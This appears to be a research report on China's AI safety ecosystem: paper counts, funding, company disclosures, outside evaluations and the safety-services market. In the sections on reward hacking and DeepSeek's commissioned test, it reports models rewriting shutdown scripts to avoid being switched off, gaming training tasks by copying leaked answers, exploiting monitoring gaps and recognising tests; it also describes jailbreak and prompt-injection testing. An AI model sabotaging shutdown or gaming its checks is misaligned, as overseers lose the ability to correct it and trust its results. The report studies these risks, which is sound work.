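| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| All of 2024 | 18 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
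| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The monthly figure rose 3.8-fold in the roughly 26 months between early 2024 and April 2026. That is about 85% a year, or a doubling every 13 or 14 months. Growth was slightly slower from June 2025 to April 2026, at 58% in ten months.

These rates are rough because the series mixes averages with single months. AI researchers often post preprints around the deadlines of big conferences, so some months are busier every year. Monthly counts also vary by chance, so if the usual output is 36 papers, a month with 30 or 42 would be unremarkable. If the usual level was really 42 in mid-2025 and 49 in the spring of 2026, growth over those ten months would be 17% instead of 58%. The rise since early 2024 would still be more than threefold, so the long-term growth is much more certain than the recent pace.

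At the end of 2024, Concordia AI thought interest might have levelled off, because researchers had published at a steady rate all year. But in June 2025 they published twice as many papers as in an average month of 2024, so any plateau was short.

Concordia AI listed 13 key groups in October 2023, under a looser rule than it used later. By May 2024 it had removed five with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader and added four, which left 11. The list grew to 24 by December 2024. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main subject.

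The jump may have occurred because the dataset grew. Judging by the monthly averages, it held about 130 papers in May 2024 and about 270 in December. If Concordia AI counted every paper since April 2023 both times, about twice as many scientists would have reached three papers by December even if nobody had changed their focus.

From December 2024 to July 2026, the monthly output of papers tripled, but the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28. Established groups may be writing far more than before, or many of the new papers may come from people who have written only one or two. Concordia AI may also have tightened its rule for what counts as a key group, as it did in 2024.

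### Universities, state laboratories and companies

Universities have 20 of the 28 groups in the 2026 count, or 71%. The other eight are at state laboratories, companies or other institutions. One is almost certainly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was on the 2024 list and now co-writes a tenth of all papers. That would leave at most seven company groups, or a quarter of the total. In 2024, Concordia AI counted two company groups out of 11 in May and five out of 24 in December, both less than a quarter.

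The two company groups in May 2024 were at Microsoft and ByteDance. Microsoft is American and the ByteDance group did its safety research in the United States, so no Chinese company had a team in China that met the standard. By December there were five company groups. If the new ones were Chinese, this was a bigger change for Chinese industry than a rise from two to five.

An institution's share of research groups does not reliably indicate its share of papers. Company researchers can write papers with university groups without having a key group of their own, as WeChat AI did with Peking University. *AI前沿指数报告2026Q1*, a report on AI research in general, found that about 60% of AI papers have authors from more than one institution, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). If safety papers are similar, many count towards both a university and a state laboratory or company.

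The same caution applies to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tenth of the total. That share would be about six papers in a month like April 2026, but the laboratory may have led some and contributed only a little help or computing power to others. Even so, one in ten is a lot for a single institution, especially one whose main purpose isn't safety. Other state bodies also publish in the field. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI knew of at least three government-backed institutions with benchmarks or evaluations for frontier safety.

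Universities also lead Chinese AI research outside safety. Caixin reported that universities and public research institutes are still central to AI research in mainland China, although influence is concentrated in leading companies and new laboratories. In the United States, company researchers work across a wider range of the field. The small number of company groups in safety may therefore reflect who publishes AI research in China more than any special neglect of safety by companies.

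Professors also have stronger reasons to publish than company engineers, who can improve a product without telling anyone how. China Economic Review pointed out in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that Chinese developers could have run safety tests privately. A paper count would miss any unpublished work. It would also give a professor's paper that no developer reads the same weight as a training method that changes the answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

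### A much broader count from Georgetown

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety research differently and gets much larger numbers. The latest edition of ETO's *AI safety* page lists 6,772 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. That is an average of 94 a month, more than Concordia AI found in April 2026 and over five times Concordia's monthly average for 2024.

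Most of the gap comes from how each organisation defines safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes a "very broad definition" that covers safety, security and related concerns. It also includes subjects beyond threats to human survival, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted when people in the field were arguing about whether questions such as bias belonged under "safety". A paper on explaining a tumour detector could easily qualify for ETO's count, but Concordia AI would reject it because the model is too small. ETO's total is closest to a count of all three kinds of work on *anquan*, while Concordia AI's is closer to a count of kind (a) alone.

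ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a huge collection of research, and the model sometimes picks the wrong ones. ETO counts an article as Chinese if at least one author is at a Chinese organisation, regardless of how much that author contributed. It searches only for articles with English titles and abstracts, so its count misses research published solely in Chinese, which probably includes a good deal of work on law and policy.

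China ranks second in ETO's table, with 12% of the world's safety articles, behind the United States with 21%. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by 66%. But when it published the previous edition, ETO noted that Chinese authors tend to be less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole. It also noted that safety made up only about 2% of AI research worldwide.

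Comparing the latest edition with the previous one would be misleading, so the fall in the American share is not good evidence that China is catching up. American organisations had a 30% share of the 45,000 articles in the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023. That is about 13,500 articles, yet the latest edition lists only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. The American count should have risen, because the new edition drops an early year and adds a recent one in a growing field. ETO has probably changed its data, its classifier or its handling of articles whose authors have no known nationality.

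ETO's list of the most productive institutions supports Concordia AI's finding about universities and public institutes. Tsinghua University ranks second in the world with 588 articles, behind Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research organisation that includes Zeng Yi's Institute of Automation, is third with 494.

Chinese companies rank much lower. ETO credits Tencent with 162 articles, Alibaba with 125 and Baidu with 76. Together they account for at most 5.4% of Chinese safety articles, or less if they co-wrote any. The three most productive American companies account for at most 7.9% of American safety articles. Companies thus produce a minority of the articles in both countries, and the difference between the countries is modest on this measure. ETO's figures don't cover 2025 or 2026, when Chinese companies released many of their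 most capable models.

### Citations and quality

Citations can partly check the common objection to counting papers, which is that Chinese researchers may write many weak ones. The average Chinese article in ETO's count has 35.5 citations, and the average American one has 48.1. But Chinese output has grown faster, so more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

ETO's list of top-cited articles takes the most-cited 10% from each year, to allow for the age of articles. It includes 916 articles with Chinese authors (13.5% of all such articles) and 1,643 with American authors (13.9%). By this measure, a Chinese safety article is almost as likely as an American one to be widely cited. Tsinghua has 145 articles on the list, more than any other institution.

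China's share of the top-cited articles has nevertheless fallen, from 20% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* to 18% in the next edition and 16% in the latest. The American share fell much further, from 58% to 30%, which again suggests a change of method.

These figures use ETO's broad definition, and citations to a paper on defending image classifiers are little evidence of the quality of Chinese research on deceptive models. For frontier safety, Concordia AI looked at the careers of the leading scientists in its 11 groups. Eight groups had someone who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and slow to change. They show that established scientists have moved into safety, but most of them probably earned their honours for other work.

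### Tracing the money through acknowledgements

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment cited the growing number of research papers as part of the evidence that China shares foreign concerns about catastrophic risks. The papers are good evidence of what Chinese scientists worry about but weaker evidence about the government, because a professor can choose to study alignment under an ordinary grant that no official intended for that purpose.

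The paper counts show that the calls naming safety can't have paid for most of the research. Chinese researchers wrote about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, or about 216 over the year. The topics that named alignment in NSFC's calls from December 2023 to November 2024 were worth about 6 million yuan, or 28,000 yuan a paper. At that rate, a team with one of the foundation's 500,000-yuan projects would have had to write 18 papers in a year. Including every safety topic in those calls raises the sum to 66,000 yuan a paper, which is still very little, and more than half of that money came from the November 2024 call, too late to pay for papers written that year. Most of the funding must have come from ordinary grants, university budgets, laboratories' core funding and companies.

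An analyst can use acknowledgements to help divide the total among these sources. Looking up the grant number listed in a paper gives the project's title and leader, and the analyst can then search for other papers that cite the same grant. If an 800,000-yuan grant appears in ten papers and two are about alignment, a first estimate of the amount spent on alignment is 160,000 yuan.

State spending on a paper is harder to estimate when the paper has several funders. For the Beijing Normal University paper on psychology and value alignment, counting all six grants in full would greatly exaggerate the amount. The articles on nuclear comparisons and on safety limits for AI are simpler cases. All three papers concern psychology, law or policy, so they illustrate the method but don't show how the leading technical groups pay for staff and processors.

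An acknowledgement also doesn't prove that a grant paid for the work. Scientists have to show results when a grant ends, which gives them a reason to mention it in papers that are only loosely related to it. An analyst who relied on preprints would miss some grants, because authors often leave out acknowledgements during anonymous review and add them only to the final version.

Searching acknowledgements for grant numbers works worst for state laboratories, because scientists who rely on core funding have no grant number to report. Such a search could therefore find more state funding for a professor's small project than for a model like SafeWork-R1.

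## How company safety work compares, from disclosures and outside tests

Chinese companies build the country's strongest AI models but rarely publish safety results for them. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a count of 857 models from nine Chinese developers. The developers had published a safety result at launch for nine of the models, and at launch or later for 31. Several companies have since disclosed more, and outside testers have found improving safeguards and some worrying behaviour. The companies have far more money and computing power than the state laboratories, but probably only a few alignment researchers each.

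### What SemiAnalysis counted

A model qualified if its developer had published a safety test result for that particular model. A general promise to test models would not count, nor would a score from someone else, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's ratings of 18 company models.

| Developers | Models | Models with a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
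| Four large firms | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives the period as 2021 to 15 September 2026 and describes the 3.6% as releases "accompanied by" a safety report. But that share includes results published after launch. The share at launch was about 1%, and a hospital that adopts a model in its first week can't use a result published six months later.

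The percentages overstate the start-ups' lead over the large firms. The large firms released an average of 135 models each, about twice as many as the start-ups, and many of these were probably small or specialised versions of a main model. A firm that tests only its main model and then releases ten smaller versions gets a low score. On average, each start-up published results for four models and each large firm for nearly three.

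SemiAnalysis could not see developers' unpublished tests, and Chinese rules make such tests likely. A company that offers generative AI to the public usually has to file a safety assessment with the internet regulator, which runs to more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The lack of a public result is therefore weak evidence that a company did no testing. But the regulator mostly wants to know what a model will say about politics and other sensitive subjects, so a filing does little to show that anyone tested the model for deception.

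### Commitments and safety teams

CAICT planned to use disclosure to follow up on the safety commitments the industry made in December 2024, but the plan had produced little in public by mid-September 2026. However, SemiAnalysis's total goes back to 2021, so it can't show whether the rate rose after companies signed.

In October 2026 Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) attributed the news to an internal email reported by the Chinese outlet The Paper. The department is meant to keep models within human intentions and safety limits, with more investment in agent safety. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) noted that The Paper called it the first of its kind at a Chinese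 frontier laboratory. Two days later, AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that Seed was looking for 10 researchers worldwide and promising long-term investment.

ByteDance had reportedly created another department with "safety" in its name two months earlier. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, heads the department, which has the same rank as Seed. But it grew out of a 2023 data team, and it finds, cleans, generates and checks training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Counting everyone in it as a safety researcher would badly inflate ByteDance's total, although better data can make a model safer.

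*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) gives the only available estimate of team sizes, with 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction at each of the main Chinese companies. If it is right, ten new researchers would at least double most of these teams. If all nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count had teams of that size, they would employ 45 to 90 people in total, fewer than the UK's AI Security Institute.

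CMLKevin and Sun run an AI safety community in China, and employees of the leading developers take their courses, so they are in a position to hear about staffing. But their staffing figure is their own estimate, and they don't explain how they reached it. They also have an interest in a low figure, because their post asks for donations and proposes placing their own staff inside the companies. It is also unclear which work counts as "harm reduction", since a company could have five people working on alignment and many more filtering forbidden text.

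### Models that game their training

CMLKevin and Sun want to work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a program with a bug and rewards the agent when the program passes a test. The agent may find the corrected version in the project's Git log, the record of past changes, and copy it. It then gets a perfect score but learns to look for leaked answers instead of fixing bugs. CMLKevin and Sun say that two-thirds of the training tasks Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks of this kind.

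Reward hacking is an alignment problem that companies have a commercial reason to solve, since customers won't pay for an agent that only appears to fix their software. Concordia AI's October 2026 newsletter covered DeepSeek's measures against it in agents. But the commercial incentive has limits. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and that their companies see delay as too costly. Outside vendors supply some of the faulty tasks, so developers also have to check tasks they did not produce.

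### Stricter releases in autumn 2026

Several developers changed how they release models in the weeks around the end of SemiAnalysis's count, and Tencent disclosed the most. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and risks. Hy4's card is 81 pages long and includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke called a first for a major Chinese AI company. SemiAnalysis would probably have counted the card among the later results because it followed the announcement, although a delay of days matters much less than one of months.

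Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026).

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, had announced a similar step on 24 October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as its most capable open-weight model, with around 3 trillion parameters. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) explained that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but preserved the model's general coding skills.

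Removing material from the training data makes more sense for an open-weight model than training it to refuse. A user who downloads the weights can often train the refusals away with a small amount of data, but has to teach the model any skill it never learned. Removal protects less well against hacking because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug to fix it has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it, and someone with enough hacking examples could supply the rest.

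Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other models, so if rival models become better at hacking, Moonshot can also release a model that is better at hacking without breaking its own rule.

Export controls that China had proposed a week earlier may also have influenced Moonshot. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover software flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and Concordia AI argued that it would not end the release of open weights. But it gave developers good reason to reduce such abilities in a model before releasing it publicly.

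Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. A staged release lets a developer control access for longer. Zhipu's staff and Concordia AI had raised the problem of losing that control in their framework for open-weight models.

Thorbecke reported that Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed lets the company monitor its use, but it also stops competitors from offering the same model more cheaply, so the decision is poor evidence of Alibaba's motives.

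Most of these measures address misuse, especially hacking. They are frontier safety work, kind (a) of the work on *anquan*, but they don't make a model more likely to follow its user's intentions. For example, an agent that can't hack can still lie about whether it has finished a task.

### The test that DeepSeek commissioned

DeepSeek paid for an outside test that did include such behaviour. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and an April version of V4 Pro.

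The terms gave Concordia AI a good deal of independence. It designed and ran the tests itself, for a fee agreed in advance that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. But Concordia AI also sells advice to organisations that work on AI, which gives it some reason to avoid a harsh verdict if it hopes to win more customers.

Concordia AI concluded that DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected tests and might help a user fix failed laboratory experiments or interpret DNA sequences. People could spot its attempts at covert manipulation more easily than its predecessor's. It refused requests to persuade people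 on harmful topics more often than its predecessor did, but much less often than the other models.

In the tests on loss of control, the model showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period. But without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced this to 12%. TC260's Framework 3.0 had listed the same behaviour as a present risk.

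Concordia AI advises caution about the 40% figure because the model often recognised that it was being tested on this benchmark. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat a shutdown script in an obviously artificial exercise as a puzzle to solve. The result is good evidence that the model can sabotage a shutdown, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often the model would do so in real use.

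When testers kept adapting their prompts to get round the DeepSeek model's safety training, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without those guardrails, so a private copy can have much less protection against misuse than DeepSeek's own service.

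Concordia AI also checked the logs for reward hacking, which can make a model look more capable than it is. The model sometimes searched directly for an answer or exploited a weakness in the test environment, although exact shortcuts were rare. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is supposed to remove this behavior.

In late October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar findings by a Chinese AI safety group about DeepSeek's latest model. The group found that the model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

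### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The DeepSeek study covers one company in detail, while Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from different developers for misuse and loss-of-control risks. It uses standard benchmarks and red-teaming, and doesn't need developers to volunteer. Concordia AI calls it China's first such platform run by a third party.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. This fits what the companies announced later in the year. A developer can reduce misuse by removing training data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests and adding filters, and customers and regulators can see the result, but nobody has an equally simple way to make an agent accept correction.

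Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported a severalfold rise in risk indices. New models probably explain much of the rise, but changes to the tests may explain some of it.

A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has studied this risk more closely. It tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic abilities behind loss of control were already present and measurable, Thorbecke reported. This finding is compatible with DeepSeek's low scores for acting secretly, because a model can have such abilities without using them against instructions.

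Foreign tests give a mixed picture of Chinese safeguards. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, tested how often models gave safe answers and how often they resisted jailbreaks. These are the scores that TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reported:

| Model | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 Thinking (MiniMax) | Over 99% | 100% |
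| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp (DeepSeek) | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen VL 32B (Alibaba) | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32b (Alibaba) | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 81% | 42% |

A Chinese start-up's model matched the best American one, while two Alibaba models scored 52 points apart on jailbreaks. A single rating for Chinese models, or even for Alibaba, would hide most of this variation. The test is about a year old, and the companies have since replaced many of these models.

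The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on their practices as well as their models. No Chinese company was among its top three. Its reviewers nevertheless praised several practices that Chinese rules require, including content labels and incident reports. They thought these rules, together with voluntary national standards, made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. They also criticized disclosure across the industry, partly because the outside reviewers companies used were not truly independent.

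### CAICT's tests and the ministry's new benchmark

The industry ministry's testers at CAICT have better access to Chinese companies than foreign reviewers do, but they publish less about each model. In July 2025 CAICT released an assessment of 15 models from three companies: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. ChinAI pointed out that CAICT keeps most of its test results anonymous, which makes them less useful to customers who want to avoid the worst models.

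Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part in CAICT's tests. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT released new results every quarter, while SuperCLUE-Safety's team had not tested a new batch of models since January 2024. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT attacked seven language models and nine models that also handle images, using methods such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

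With Ant Group, a financial technology company, CAICT examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and found sensitive categories of content in 6% of cases, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had a similar concern when it trained SafeWork-R1 to reason more briefly. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled under attack.

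A state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The models that companies restricted in autumn 2026 followed about a year later.

Much of the testing serves product buyers, as CAICT's 2026 programme shows. Companies could register for evaluations in June and July and receive certificates. Besides language models, the tests covered AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models, and tools that automate security work. For the second quarter, CAICT also tested agents similar to OpenClaw. It found their content mostly under control, apart from some hallucinations, but recorded high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Years of strict content rules may explain the difference, since they have given developers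 much more practice at controlling a model's text than its actions.

The industry ministry is also building a benchmark through another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. In July 2026 the centre invited companies and experts to help, arguing that existing tests did not meet complex governance needs. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human judgement with automated stress tests and fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks.

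Only value alignment clearly suggests kind (a), and even that is doubtful. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, and the internet regulator's filing rules also have 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. If the centre borrowed the regulator's list, "value alignment" may largely mean keeping a model's answers within official values.

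### What customers pay safety firms for

The filing rules have created a market for safety services. To launch a chatbot, a company needs the long assessment, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and a model that handles sensitive questions correctly. The company has to test the model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ChinaTalk. The model should refuse forbidden questions without refusing ordinary ones. A five-person start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings.

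A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models and approached vendors on Taobao, a large shopping site. The vendors quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for a full generative AI filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days, followed by about four months of official review, with a full refund if the regulator refused. That vendor claimed to know what reviewers wanted, but the customer would still have to improve the model.

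Customers may recover the cost, because many cities and districts offer rewards, research subsidies or cheap computing to companies that have completed a filing, some worth millions of yuan. Not every company qualifies, and some schemes are competitive. But a successful applicant could receive more public money after passing a content review than the 500,000 yuan NSFC offered for a project in its first alignment call.

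More specialised firms sell technical work as well. RealAI tests customers' models by attacking them, and it also sells content filters and monitoring after launch. Its researchers publish on interpretability and loss of control. BotSmart sells filing services and tests models for "ideological alignment", using its own model to grade their answers. NetEase, a games and internet company, has done frontier safety work for Zhipu, assessing its models for dangerous abilities before release. RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had, so it is hard to judge how many companies buy more than compliance services.

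BotSmart estimated China's AI safety market at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and predicted 242 billion by 2028, with growth of 22.3% a year. These figures are inconsistent, because reaching 242 billion would take growth of about 28% a year. Filings also can't make up most of this market. Even if all 6,000 had cost the highest price that ChinaTalk heard, they would total 480 million yuan, about 0.5% of the 2024 figure. BotSmart's estimate probably includes much of the cybersecurity industry, which the word *anquan* also covers.

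ChinaTalk doubted the forecast for other reasons. Many companies build on Chinese models that have already passed review, which makes their own filings easier. Regulators have also rarely enforced anything on biological weapons or misaligned models, so companies have little need to pay for tests of those risks. That could change if regulators held companies liable for what their agents do, such as making purchases or deleting files. Companies would then need to know how an agent behaves under pressure, which they can't learn from a list of banned words.

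### Companies and state laboratories compared

The table shows the evidence on companies alongside the evidence on the state laboratories. The figures in a row often measure different things, so they are only a guide to scale.

| | Companies | State laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment staff | An estimated 5 to 10 at each main company | No published total; 21 people wrote one benchmark in Beijing |
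| Money | Revenue and investment; DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in one round | Core funding, with no published share for safety |
| Publication | Safety results for 31 of 857 models | Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a tenth of frontier safety papers |
| Computing power | Meituan trained a model on 50,000 chips | Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its safety training software on over 1,000 |
| Access to the strongest models | Full access, including before release | Mostly after release, through open weights or an ordinary user's interface |

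The state laboratories may have slightly more people working mainly on safety than the companies do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a centre devoted to it, and Beijing has an institute. But companies could draw researchers away with better pay and equipment. *Around the Horn* mentions prominent young AI scientists, including a developer of DeepSeek-V2, who have chosen large technology firms. The new ByteDance department will be hiring from the same small pool.

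Companies could easily outspend the state on alignment. DeepSeek's funding round was larger than NSFC's budget for 2026. One percent of the round, or 500 million yuan, would be more than eighty times what NSFC's calls offered for topics that explicitly mention alignment. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it will spend close to that much on alignment.

State laboratories clearly publish more safety work than companies do, based on the paper counts. In its risk report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory named the models it tested, and according to the newsletter Import AI, the results were much like those of Western laboratories. A company has less to gain from publishing such a report, because a bad score for its own model helps its competitors.

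**Computing power.** Meituan, best known for food delivery, used its 50,000 Chinese chips to train LongCat-2.0, a model with a trillion parameters. That is about fifty times as many processors as the Shanghai AI Laboratory used in its software test. The chips differ, and the laboratory surely owns more than it used in that test, so the true gap in computing power may be much smaller. Large companies are still adding to their lead. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) includes a report that they increasingly buy Nvidia's B300 chips directly, despite American export controls.

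Companies' biggest advantage in safety work is access to their own models. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Zhipu's engineers could examine GLM-5.2 during training, compare early versions and change the rewards if it began to cheat, while researchers elsewhere had to wait for the company to release the weights.

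Open weights make up for much of this. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used them to retrain an Alibaba model as SafeWork-R1, and any university can use them to examine a model's internal activity. Peking University researchers found a flaw in DeepSeek-R1 that made it reason endlessly. A short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could trigger the flaw, as could some strings of random characters. An attacker could use such a flaw to waste a company's computing power.

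Outsiders studying released weights can't observe unwanted behavior develop during training, and they can't study models that companies keep closed. If other developers follow Alibaba and keep their most powerful models closed, state laboratories will fall further behind in studying the systems that matter most for frontier safety, unless the companies give them special access.

### Where state and company work overlap

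State money is also reaching the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led its 50-billion-yuan funding round. Large institutional investors, including the Chinese government, put in 30 billion yuan. Liang kept full voting control, according to ETO's summary of a Chinese trade publication. The summary doesn't give the government's share of the 30 billion.

A stake of this kind, unlike a research grant, buys part of a business, and an investor normally hopes for a return. If DeepSeek spends some of the money on work on reward hacking or another outside test, public funds will have helped pay for alignment research that no official requested. Liang has full voting control, so he can also decide to spend nothing on safety. Counting DeepSeek's safety work as part of the state effort would therefore exaggerate what the government has chosen to support, but leaving it out would miss any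 public money spent on it.

Companies also take part in the state's work. The industry ministry's research centre is recruiting them to build the benchmark that will test their models. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that CAICT wrote its report on *anquan* with people from two ministries and from the AI Industry Alliance, to which companies belong. Developers know better than anyone how their models fail, so a benchmark written without them would probably be worse, but they also have a reason to favour tests they can already pass.

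## What researchers, officials and critics say explains the pattern

The Chinese state offers little grant money explicitly for alignment, yet Chinese universities and a few state laboratories publish more alignment research every year. Observers give four main explanations for the limited funding: the state puts growth before safety, safety institutions exist mainly for diplomacy, officials mean political control when they talk about safety, and independent researchers lack donors and the legal freedom to operate. The first explanation fits the grant calls best. The shortage of donors helps explain why private money hasn't made up the difference.

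The evidence comes mostly from interviews, essays and accounts of visits, from which we can learn what people want and believe but not how much anyone spends. A professor's failure to get an alignment grant is good evidence that such grants are scarce, but the professor is unlikely to know what the Shanghai AI Laboratory spends on processors. Sources also have interests that may affect what they say. A Chinese scientist may not want to criticise a funder, and a former American official may want to defend a policy they worked on.

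### Growth before safety

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of a dozen experts Derek Thompson questioned for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), said Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. China's biggest AI policy of recent years, "AI+", applies AI to manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Americans tend to ask whether each new result brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, but Sheehan thought China's political leaders had not decided in advance that AI progress was leading to AGI.

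The national major programme of 2026 closely matches a view of AI as a better machine tool, since 38 of up to 43 projects would build scientific agents or prepare scientific data. An official who holds this view wants AI to be reliable and may pay for software that catches fake citations, but has less reason to pay for research on whether a model would deceive its developers.

The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) wrote in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that once the leadership identifies a technology as strategic, it uses subsidies, procurement and research funding to push local governments, companies, banks and research institutes in the same direction. Safety researchers can get some of that money, but they usually have to present their work as a contribution to industry.

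In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Concordia AI founder Brian Tse linked public optimism about AI to China's recent economic history. Since his parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s, China's output per person has risen more than 140-fold, and extreme poverty has fallen from about 88% in the early 1980s to almost zero. In one survey Tse cited, Chinese respondents thought AGI could threaten human existence but still wanted developers to build it, because they believed people could largely control the risks.

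A larger survey by KPMG, an accounting firm, had similar results. It found that 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warned against taking this at face value, because censors remove criticism of AI policy. The authorities also suspended the social media account of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised surveillance and a proposed national online identity system. Censorship makes it hard to know whether the public shares the state's priorities.

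Chinese developers have another reason to spend little on alignment. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American alignment and security work. A ministry could reason the same way, since published methods are free to copy. But American companies don't publish everything, and a safeguard designed for a closed model may be useless on a model whose weights anyone can download.

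Officials may also think they could stop a dangerous AI without new research. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggested that Beijing might respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up the people responsible. Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, reported on the Cognitive Revolution that officials and researchers seemed relaxed about open-weight models, partly because the state could press cloud companies to remove a model and trace illicit copies by their electricity use. This wouldn't work for copies abroad, and it assumes that someone notices the danger in time. In Framework 3.0, TC260 was less confident about stopping a dangerous AI, and listed models that had sabotaged their own shutdown.

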